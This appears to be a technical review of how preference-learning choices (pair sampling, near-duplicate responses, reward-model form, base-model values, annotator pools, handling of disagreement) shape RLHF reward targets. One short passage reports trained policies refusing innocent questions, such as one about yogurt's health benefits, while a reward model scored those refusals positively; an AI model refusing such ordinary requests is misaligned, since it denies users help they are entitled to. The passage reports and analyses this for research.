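If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the mix of pairs has no effect on the target, provided that comparisons still link all the responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show why. Apart from a constant, the logistic loss is an average over pairs of the mismatch between the actual and predicted shares, weighted by how often each pair comes up. When one score can reproduce every share, all the mismatches can be zero at once, whatever the weights. When no score can, the weights determine which mismatches training will tolerate. (Xing finds the same dependence on sampling for choices shaped by limited attention.)

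Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if the fitted model mispredicts how often one response beats another for any pair, some other distribution over the same responses would produce different rewards. If developers sample one response in that pair more often, the error gets more weight, so the predicted and actual win totals no longer match and the rewards have to change.

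The order of the rewards depends less on which responses are compared than their sizes do. Chen and colleagues prove that the order stays the same under any independent draws if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that preferences between responses far apart in the order are at least as strong as those between closer ones. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model always have this property, as do many others. The running example lacks it, since only 55% prefer A to C while everyone prefers B to C.

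The pairwise preference model used in Nash learning avoids the problem in principle. With unlimited data, it learns each pair's share separately, so Munos and colleagues conclude that how often each pair appears doesn't matter, as long as every pair appears at least once. Nash learning would choose A in every row of the table. With finite data or an imperfect network, the model will still be more accurate on the pairs that appear most often in its training data.

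### Near-copies count as extra votes

Developers can unintentionally change the draws by including several versions of the same answer. Suppose they draw evenly from a list with ten versions of A, nine of B and one of C. C makes up 5% of the list, and A comes first. Adding two paraphrases of C raises its share to 14% and puts B first, although nobody has learned anything new about what people want. Adding paraphrases of a response can even lower that response's rank. If the list has one version of each response, B comes first. Adding eight paraphrases of B reduces C's share to 9% and puts A first.

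Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones, and have long known that the Borda count is sensitive to them. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to reward models. They call a training method robust if adding a response sufficiently similar to an existing one leaves all the existing rewards almost unchanged and gives the newcomer almost the same reward as its twin. Standard training fails this test. Their alternative works as follows:

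1. Represent each response as a point in a space, for example by using a language model's numerical embedding of the text, so that similar responses lie close together.
2. Assign every point in the space to the nearest response in the dataset. A response's weight is the share of the space assigned to it.
3. Multiply the loss for each pair by the product of the two responses' weights, and minimise the total. (A small penalty on large rewards uses the same weights.)

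Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this method with a square that has responses at three of its corners. The responses have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy is added next to the third response, that response's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Their combined weight of 0.42 is close to the original 0.375, and the other two weights fall only slightly. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust if people's rewards change smoothly across the space.

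The researchers tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-copies, the highest average reward under standard training moved from romance to art, while the weighted method's averages hardly changed. The researchers built this case to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how often it occurs in real datasets.

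The reweighting also doesn't remove the one-tenth threshold. Rewards now follow a Borda score that uses shares of the space instead of shares of the draws, so B beats A whenever C's region covers more than a tenth of the space. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space, all of which the designers choose. Under Nash learning, exact copies don't affect the maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

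Near-copies are probably common, because developers usually get their responses by sampling language models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, while random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models to the same request were nearly as alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers were about a river, and a smaller group were about a weaver. We can't tell from these figures how many answers are clones in Procaccia and colleagues' sense, because answers to the same request will always be somewhat similar, and annotators may care about differences that an embedding misses.

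### Preferences that no comparison can reveal

The problem is more serious when the models never produce one of the responses. If they write only B and C, all the annotators pick B and the dataset looks unanimous, although 55% of them rank A first and 45% rank it last. Asking more people to compare B and C would not reveal the disagreement about A.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of gap. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in values, with one at each end of a dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer of Llama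 3.3, an open model from Meta.

The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The researchers scored each person by the values in the answers that person chose. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to classify the responses. GPT-4o was 80–91% accurate on the answers written for the survey.

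People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, while the models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores. Some of the spread among people must be chance, since each person saw only a third of the prompts, and choosing among prepared answers is a different task from writing one. Neither problem affects a second result. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model, as a developer might for annotation, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help.

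Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely. They did this by asking a single model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. The set then included a traditional answer 60% of the time and a survival-oriented one 53% of the time, even though the instruction mentioned neither.

To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and varied only the source of the responses. A GPT-4o judge always picked the response closer to a given value, such as tradition, and models were trained on its choices. With ordinary sampling, the trained models beat the original ones at expressing that value only about half the time, close to chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated sampling from one model, the trained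 models won about 70–90% of the time. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the win rates may not match human opinion. But because the judge's preferences stayed the same throughout, the experiment is unusually direct evidence that the choice of responses can determine whether a model learns a preference at all.

The team used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree.

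Diverse responses let more people express what they want, but they can also change the ranking. If a diversity prompt raises C from 5% of draws to 25%, standard training moves B ahead of A. Developers who build a dataset to represent more views therefore still have to decide how much each kind of response should count.

### When the trained model supplies the next comparisons

Developers often train in rounds, with annotators judging responses from the latest policy, so the comparison distribution changes as training proceeds. In the running example, the first reward model is fitted to evenly spread pairs. A policy optimised against it from an even starting point, with a drift penalty of β = 0.5, produces C only 3% of the time. A new reward model fitted to that policy's responses will rank A first, reversing the first round's result. Munos and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model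 must be completely relearned after each round, whereas a model of pairwise preferences can keep what it has learned.

Continuously updating the source of the comparisons changes IPO's target. On a fixed dataset, IPO favours responses that beat the ones in the dataset. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, prove that if both responses always come from the current policy, the solution is the equilibrium of the game used in Nash learning, with a penalty for drift. In the running example with β = 0.05 and an even reference policy, a policy trained with IPO on fixed and evenly spread comparisons produces B 91% of the time and A 9%. With the same people and loss formula but comparisons drawn from the policy itself, it produces A 69% of the time and B 29%.

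This equivalence doesn't hold for DPO in general. Calandriello and colleagues show that with two responses, the online versions of DPO and IPO agree only if people are evenly split between them. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the usual RLHF solution is still a solution of online DPO. This fits the earlier point that the draws don't matter in that case.

Training in rounds may also fail to converge. Chen and colleagues analyse IPO when the policy supplies some of the next round's responses and may also replace the reference policy. If majority preferences form a cycle, large updates based mostly on the policy's own responses can keep the policy moving from one response to another indefinitely. If preferences are strongly transitive, the same settings push nearly all the probability onto the top response. Smaller updates, more responses from a fixed source and a fixed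 reference policy all help stabilise training, and Chen and colleagues prove that it converges when these effects are strong enough.

They saw both patterns in simulations based on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings from NVIDIA. The simulations used 118 sets of four responses with cycles and 4,924 sets that were strongly transitive. The cycles are somewhat artificial, because the researchers compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness. They also simulated the probabilities directly instead of training language models, so it remains uncertain how often this happens in real training.

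### Data or procedure?

How often each pair of responses appears in a dataset is in one sense data, but it contains no information about what anyone prefers. Pukdee and colleagues define separate distributions for the share preferring each response in a pair and for how often the pair appears.

Developers can also change the frequencies after collecting the annotations. In a dataset with equal numbers of each pair, counting every A–B comparison 9.5 times as much as the others has the same effect as reducing C to 5% of the draws, and puts A first by 0.10. Leaving the weights unchanged is also a choice, though usually not one made with the annotators' interests in mind. So for pairs that annotators have judged, the weights are better regarded as part of the aggregation procedure.

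Reweighting cannot, however, recover preferences for pairs that nobody has judged. The data therefore impose a limit through which responses they include, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this limit can be severe in practice.

Someone who thinks the data fixes the target might sensibly propose, as a neutral standard, that annotators compare the responses users will encounter. Those responses come from the trained policy, which depends on the reward model, the loss and the drift penalty, so under this standard developers can't specify the comparison distribution until they have chosen the rest of the procedure.

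## What does the model's own form add to the target?

Most of the results so far assume that each response's reward can be set independently of the others. A real reward model computes every reward from the same weights, so raising one response's reward changes the rewards of others. The set of reward functions that the model can represent (its function class) can therefore change the target even when the annotators, the pairs and the loss stay the same.

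Suppose the reward model scores each response by multiplying its length by a single weight. Then either longer responses always score higher or shorter ones always do. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that such a model can produce only two of the six possible rankings of three responses with different lengths.

In the running example, 55% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. A model that can assign any rewards ranks B first. The table shows what a model that uses only length learns from the same votes when annotators compare every pair equally often and the lengths are evenly spaced.

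| Responses from shortest to longest | Fitted ranking | Reward gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | 0.46 |
| B, A, C | B, A, C | 0.76 |
| A, C, B | B, C, A | 0.24 |

In the first row, B can't rank first because its length lies between the other two. In the third row, C ranks above A, although 55% of people prefer A to C. More votes would not change any of these rankings, but adding a suitable second feature would put B first and C last in every row.

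### Reversing a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies this restriction under the name linear social choice. Each response is a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The paper assumes that each annotator also judges by a weighted sum, with their own weights, so the model could match any single annotator exactly.

Even so, the paper proves that Bradley–Terry training can give one response a lower reward than another even when everybody prefers the first, which violates Pareto optimality. Other common convex (bowl-shaped) losses can do the same, and all of these losses, including Bradley–Terry, can also violate pairwise majority consistency. Bradley–Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality when the function class is unrestricted, so the Pareto violation comes from combining the loss with a restricted class.

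The proof starts with three responses whose features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of annotators value both features equally, so they rank the responses in that order. The other third dislike the first feature and ignore the second, so they rank them in reverse. The best-fitting reward is about 0.47 times the first feature and gives the second no weight.

Now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of the third response has slightly less of the first feature, and its gain in the second is twice as large as that loss. The larger group prefers the copy because the gain outweighs the loss, and the smaller group prefers it because it has less of the first feature. But the fitted reward ignores the second feature, so it ranks the copy below the original. If the copies are close enough to the originals, adding them hardly changes the fit, and training reverses a preference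 that everyone shares. (Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong value in the published proof, but say that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

### A limited budget

Hollender and Kraiczy explain this failure with an example that needs only one annotator. Response P has features (1, 0), Q has (0, 0) and R has (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator's weights are 0.5 and 1, so P is worth 0.5, R is worth 0.05 and Q is worth 0. (A range of other numbers would also work.) The model must pick two weights whose squares add up to 1.

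The model ranks R above Q only if its second weight is larger than its first, which keeps the first below 0.71. But a large first weight widens P's lead over both other responses. Because P's features differ much more from theirs than R's do from Q's, widening that lead lowers the loss more than ranking R above Q would. The best weights are about 1.00 and 0.06, which wrongly rank Q above R. Their total loss is 1.34, while any weights that rank all three responses correctly have a loss of at least 1.49.

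Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit on the weights as a budget. Training uses it mostly to fit comparisons that are common or that involve large differences in features, because getting those wrong raises the loss more. With one annotator, this problem arises only if the weights are limited, since otherwise scaling up the correct weights would push the loss towards zero. When annotators disagree, no explicit limit is necessary. A large reward gap on a disputed pair strongly contradicts some annotator and so raises the loss, which keeps the weights small. In the example with near-copies, the unanimous pair differs so little that ranking it wrongly barely raises the loss.

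Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can fail too, so a more flexible model is not a guaranteed remedy. In their counterexample, two thirds of annotators care only about having more of one feature, and the rest only about having more of another. Among most of the responses, each gain in the first feature comes with a larger loss in the second. A reward that decreases as either feature increases then fits all the disputed pairs as well as any reward could, and no other polynomial of that degree fits them as well. As a result, a response with slightly more of both features than another gets a lower reward, although every annotator prefers it.

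This counterexample needs 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A high enough degree would avoid the problem on any one dataset, but a larger dataset could then cause it again at that degree. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. These proofs show that bad cases exist, not that they are common, and the cases require carefully placed responses.

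Better data can help where a bigger model doesn't. In a linear model, a comparison matters only through the difference between two lists of features, which has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the directions cover the space evenly and all the lengths are equal, a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs that nobody compared. (At least two annotators must have different preferences, or no best fit may exist.)

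The result follows from symmetry, which makes one annotator's loss depend only on the angle between the model's weights and the annotator's own, for model weights of a given overall size. If the model reversed a unanimous preference, turning its weights towards that preference would bring them closer to every annotator's weights and reduce the loss for all of them. Spreading the comparisons evenly across directions is not enough on its own, since Pareto optimality can still fail when comparisons in some directions are longer than in others. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences before computing the loss, but evening out the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

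Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with such ideal data. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the reward to agree with the 51% on every comparison, but training produces weights between the two sets. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here, because a shift of two percentage points would replace one group's ranking with the other's. Their doubt is reasonable, but no similar objection applies to Pareto optimality.

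### What it costs to enforce the axioms

Switching to another voting rule does not necessarily solve the problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that if rewards must be weighted sums, every rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote can violate Pareto optimality. These rules include the majority-vote loss that Xiao and colleagues propose, as well as versions of Copeland. The Kemeny rule can also violate Pareto optimality when it is limited to rankings that a weighted sum can produce.

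The paper's own rule builds a ranking from the top down. For each position, it considers the responses that a weighted sum could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The result satisfies both axioms, but the method works only if at least one weighted sum agrees with all the unanimous preferences. Such a sum always exists if annotators judge by weighted sums of the model's features, but it may not exist otherwise.

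Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and measure how far rewards must depart from weighted sums to satisfy both axioms. They give each response its own adjustment and find the smallest total adjustment that lets the rewards satisfy the axioms by a chosen margin. The total is zero exactly when a weighted sum can meet that margin without adjustments. They remove enough majority preferences to break any cycle, but never a unanimous one.

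Each adjustment belongs to one response in the dataset, so the adjustments can't help with new responses. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the weighted sum for each pair it gets wrong on its own, and the researchers keep only the weighted sum. They tested this version on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups to deliberate over. Five people had ranked four statements on each question, and each trial used 500 questions and 768 features.

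| Preferences that the weighted sum reverses | Bradley–Terry training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 17.5% | 1.4% |

The overall reduction is 16 percentage points. Since both methods fit a weighted sum of the same features, most of the violations under standard training come from how it chooses the weights, not from a limit on what weighted sums can represent. But the researchers counted violations on the same rankings they had fitted. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, a model can fit closely without learning anything that carries over to new questions. The 2.2% figure still shows that standard training sometimes reverses unanimous preferences on real data, at least in small panels and with a linear model.

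### Detail that exposes disagreement

Features also determine which responses a model can tell apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The excess loss is the gap between the model's loss and the loss of an ideal predictor that knows how people would split on every pair:

$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

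Here p is the true share of people who prefer one response to the other, and p̃ is the average of that share over all pairs that the model represents identically. Δr is the reward gap, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. The first part is information that the representation discards. The second is disagreement that the representation preserves but the model's scores do not fit.

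In their example, two thirds of people prefer S to T, two thirds prefer T to U, and two thirds prefer U to S. The responses have two yes-or-no features: S is (1, 0), T is (0, 1) and U is (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish S from U. T loses to S by two to one and beats U by two to one, so it splits evenly with the two combined. A constant reward fits that even split exactly, so the second part is zero. The first part is 0.057 for each pair of different responses, because the model predicts an even split where the true split is two to one.

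A model given both features discards no information, so the first part of its excess loss is zero. But the votes now fail Xing's loop test, since the log-odds sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, instead of zero. By symmetry, the model's best reward is still constant. The extra feature therefore exposes the disagreement but leaves the excess loss at 0.057, all of it now in the second part.

Dong and colleagues looked for this pattern in three real datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi types (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). In all three, the first part fell and the second rose as they made the representation finer. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse.

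The split is exact, but that conclusion needs qualifying. A model with a finer representation can always give the same rewards as one with a coarser representation, so with a perfect fit the total excess loss can't rise. If it does rise, the cause must be something else, such as incomplete fitting. The results are better evidence that the representation affects which disagreements a model has to aggregate. Two responses with the same representation get the same reward, however people vote between them.

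### Values from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to associate some answers with some questions. Even if two such models can represent the same reward function, they may score answers differently where the comparisons don't determine the scores.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

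Across 54 such questions, Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did when the question asked for something good. Gemma-based models favoured words about communion, such as "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The base models' word probabilities showed the same pattern before preference training.

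To separate the effect of the base model from that of the data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in values between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. On a second dataset, more comparisons reduced the gap, and about 100,000 seemed necessary to mitigate it. But reward models trained from Qwen, a base model from Alibaba, still differed in values from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons.

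A clear gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too. More data can therefore reduce inherited values, but how much data is needed depends on the base model and the training method, and no single threshold is likely to hold for every value.

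One-word answers make these differences easy to measure, but they are probably rare in preference datasets, so the test uses inputs about which the comparisons contain little information. Unlimited data would correct the base model's influence on pairs that annotators keep judging, as far as the function class allows, but not on kinds of responses that never appear in the comparisons. The reward for those responses depends on how the network generalises, and partly on text that the base model's developers collected for another purpose.

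### Same data, different rewards

Reward models can disagree even when they share a base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) built ten reward models from the same frozen copy of Gemma by training a separate scoring part for each on the same preference data. On test questions about chat, safety and reasoning, the variance of the ten scores for the same response averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of more than 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 2 points higher than another is preferred with 88% probability.

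The researchers also checked whether the models differed only by constants, which would have been harmless, and found that they did not. Statisticians and computer scientists call this model multiplicity, meaning that models score about equally well on a benchmark but differ on individual cases. Christian and colleagues trace the term to a 2022 paper by Black, Raghavan and Barocas. Differences between base models recur across versions and sizes of the same family, so they are more systematic than differences between separately trained scoring parts, which may be largely accidental.

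More comparisons should reduce accidental differences on the kinds of responses they cover, although the experiment did not vary the amount of data, so it can't show how quickly. Averaging several models' scores would also make the result less dependent on any one training run. But it would leave in place anything all the models share, such as the values of a common base model or a function class that can't represent what people want.

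These disagreements matter most when a policy learns to exploit one particular reward model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies that, when told to give harmlessness a high priority, refused innocent questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, while a held-out harmlessness model scored them negatively. The two models may have learned from different labels, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the model's form. It does show that the choice between two models with the same intended target can determine whether a policy is rewarded for such refusals.

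## How much do the choice of annotators and the handling of disagreement change trained models?

In the running example, changing either the annotators or the voting rule can move first place from B to A. We need experiments that vary both, using real people's judgements, to find out which matters more in practice. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on ratings from different groups of people, then on differently processed versions of the same ratings. Their headline figures suggest that how ratings are processed matters more than who gives them, but the figures are in different units and come from datasets of different sizes.

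### The people and their ratings

The researchers recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 5,475 ratings of each quality, or 27,375 in total, across 1,761 responses, so about three people rated each response.

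All the prompts concerned gender. An uncensored language model wrote the responses, sometimes under an instruction to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Because everyone drew from the same pool, topic shouldn't explain differences between groups. But the results may not carry over to requests for recipes or code, and men and women might disagree about gender unusually often.

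Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. This figure is a difference in odds. If half of women would agree that a response is toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. The same conversion applies to the other gaps:

- Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of finding a response emotionally aware, which turns 50% into 59%.
- Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals on the same quality, which turns 50% into 56%.
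- People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than people aged 18 to 30 of finding a response helpful, which turns 50% into 37%.

Living in Germany instead of the United States made no statistically significant difference on any quality. Seven of the 70 comparisons reached roughly the 1% significance level. Chance alone would produce fewer than one, so at least some of the differences are probably real.

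People within each group also disagreed a lot. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

### Training on one group at a time

For the first experiment, the researchers used DPO to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, treating the higher-rated of two responses as the preferred one. They used the same number of ratings for each group in a comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored each trained model's answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and labeled each answer as emotionally aware or not.

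Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than models trained on Black participants'. The paper's introduction rounds these gaps slightly differently, to between 3.4 and 5.0 points. No group's toxicity ratings significantly changed the models' emotional awareness scores, or vice versa.

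Conservative and Black participants found more emotional awareness in the responses, yet models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Both findings can hold because DPO uses only the order of two responses. A group that rated everything one point higher would produce the same training pairs, apart from ties at the top of the scale. The differences between trained models must therefore come from how each group ranked the responses, or from chance.

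Chance is harder to rule out than the reported p-values of 0.01 or less suggest. The gaps were consistent across all seven models, but every model learned from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, and they supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality, so a few unusual raters would have affected all seven models. Training models on two random halves of one group would show how large a gap chance alone can produce.

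### Scales, disagreement and optimisers

The second experiment used the same annotators throughout and changed the rating scale. Training on the original five-point toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 24.2 points. Merging the ratings into three categories reduced the effect to 22.5 points, and using two categories reduced it to 19.8. The five-point scale was 22% more effective than the two-category one. Because annotators used only the five-point scale, the experiment measures the effect of discarding detail after collection. The two-category version also had less training data, because it left out neutral ratings.

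The third experiment compared five ways of handling disagreement about a response's toxicity:

| Labels kept for each response | Approximate number of labels | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 24.2 points |
| The average, rounded to the nearest category | 1,761 | 22.9 points |
| The most common rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 15.8 points |
| One rating chosen at random | 1,761 | 14.6 points |
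| The shared rating, if everyone agreed | 260 | 3.9 points |

(The last count comes from the overall disagreement rate of about 85%.) Keeping every rating was 53% more effective than majority vote and about six times as effective as requiring unanimity.

The fourth experiment trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, using either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points and raised emotional awareness by 8.4, compared with 2.0 and 2.9 for GRPO.

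This ranking of optimisers does not hold everywhere. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's engineers compared GRPO with an online version of DPO in a chatbot product with millions of users. The GRPO model scored 1.52% higher on a measure of how regularly people used the product. The engineers used a large reward model to score each new response during GRPO training, and they suggest that GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the sampled responses.

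### Does processing matter more than people?

The 22% and 53% figures are relative changes, while the gaps of 3.5 to 4.9 between groups are in percentage points, so the two sets can't be compared directly. In percentage points, the five-point scale beat the binary scale by 4.4, close to the gaps between groups. Keeping every rating beat majority vote by 8.4, about twice as much.

Even that advantage may come mostly from the amount of data. Keeping every rating and keeping one at random have nearly the same target, because a randomly chosen rater gives each answer as often as the whole pool does, so with unlimited data both should produce the same model. Yet keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 9.6 points more than keeping one at random, a larger gap than its 8.4-point lead over majority vote. The obvious explanation is that it had three times as many ratings to learn from, and Ali and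 colleagues do not report equalising the dataset sizes. The difference in size is an even bigger problem for the unanimous set, which had about a twentieth of the data.

Comparing majority vote with averaging is fairer, since both leave one label per response, and averaging did better by 7.1 points. The processing rule can therefore matter even when the number of labels is the same. But with three raters and five possible answers, there is often no majority. If the ratings are 1, 4 and 5, majority vote picks one of them at random, while averaging gives about 3. This probably explains why majority vote was only 1.2 points better than picking a rater at random.

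Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority vote discards. But averaging the ratings also hides disagreement, and it did almost as well as using the full set of ratings. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using every rating than for preserving disagreement.

A lower toxicity score also doesn't show that a model is closer to any group's values. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer against one written definition of toxicity, and two human experts who checked 50 responses agreed with its scores 85% of the time. A model with a lower score might suit women better and men worse, or suit both better. A single score also can't separate the effect of more data, which could push a model further in a direction most raters share, from the effect of different raters, which could change that direction.

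Other results from the fourth experiment suggest that much of the change was in a shared direction. Training on emotional awareness alone lowered toxicity by 14.6 points. Training on toxicity alone raised emotional awareness by 6.8 points, which was not significantly less than the 8.3-point gain from training on emotional awareness.

A more direct test is to ask the people whose values the data represent. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, 2026) did this for models trained on a dataset derived from a cross-country survey of values. In a blind comparison, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged these models' responses more representative of their national values. This is better evidence that the choice of people can change a model in ways those people recognise.

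Ali and colleagues show that both the choice of annotators and the handling of disagreement can change a model's behaviour, but their study can't establish which has the larger effect. The answer would also depend on which groups and procedures researchers compared. Requiring unanimity on a five-point scale is an extreme procedure, whereas men and women are two large groups whose ratings overlap heavily.

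### Experts and crowdworkers

Developers more often choose between expert and crowdworker annotators than between male and female ones. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much the choice between experts and crowdworkers matters in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

The experts disagreed with each other half the time, so Jha first looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two pools still gave different labels on 23.6% of these, including cases where one pool called a tie, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, and Jha does not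 report how often two separate pools of crowdworkers would contradict each other.

The measured difference between annotator pools can also change more than tenfold depending on how one combines the judgements within each pool. The pools chose opposite winners in 2.5% of the 10,461 comparisons if a split pool counts as a tie, but in 29.8% under the tie-breaking rule that Jha used for the main ranking.

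Despite all this, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order in both datasets. Jha shows that this agreement depended partly on how far apart the models were. Switching pools changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Most of the models were far enough apart to keep their places, but two were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed places 28% of the time.

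When more models fall within the same range of win rates, the gaps between them are smaller. If the models were evenly spaced, switching pools would have an 86% chance of changing the order of ten models and a 99.97% chance of changing the order of twenty. These estimates assume that each model's shift is independent and roughly bell-shaped, and six models are too few to test this well. The estimates also count any swap, including one between two models of nearly equal quality.

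A reward model learns from individual comparisons, and Jha conjectures that it would inherit the disagreement between annotator pools. That depends on whether the disagreement is systematic. If experts and crowdworkers differ at random, training on thousands of comparisons will largely average the differences out. But if experts consistently penalise a factual error that crowdworkers miss, models trained on the two pools will learn different rewards. Jha did not train any reward models, so the experiment does not test the conjecture.

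Jha tested three language models as judges, which developers increasingly use in place of human annotators. All three agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Replacing annotators with a model therefore doesn't avoid the choice between crowdworkers and experts. The judges' settings mattered even more. When Jha changed only one judge's answer format, the judge repeated its earlier verdict on just 47.2% of items.

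### Three labels per pair at Meta

Nie and colleagues directly tested how the handling of disagreement affects reward models. Their chatbot plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and annotators judge which of two replies is more engaging. For the experiment, three annotators judged each pair. They then trained reward models on three versions of the labels and tested whether the models predicted the preferred reply.

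| Training labels | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The three versions performed almost equally well. The versions of a second kind of reward model, which reads both replies together, differed by less than one percentage point.

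Requiring unanimity did far more damage in Ali and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that annotators agree more easily when they have two options than when they have five. Three people choosing at random all agree 25% of the time when comparing two replies, but only 4% of the time on a five-point scale. Filtering for unanimity therefore usually removes much less data from pairwise comparisons than from five-point ratings.

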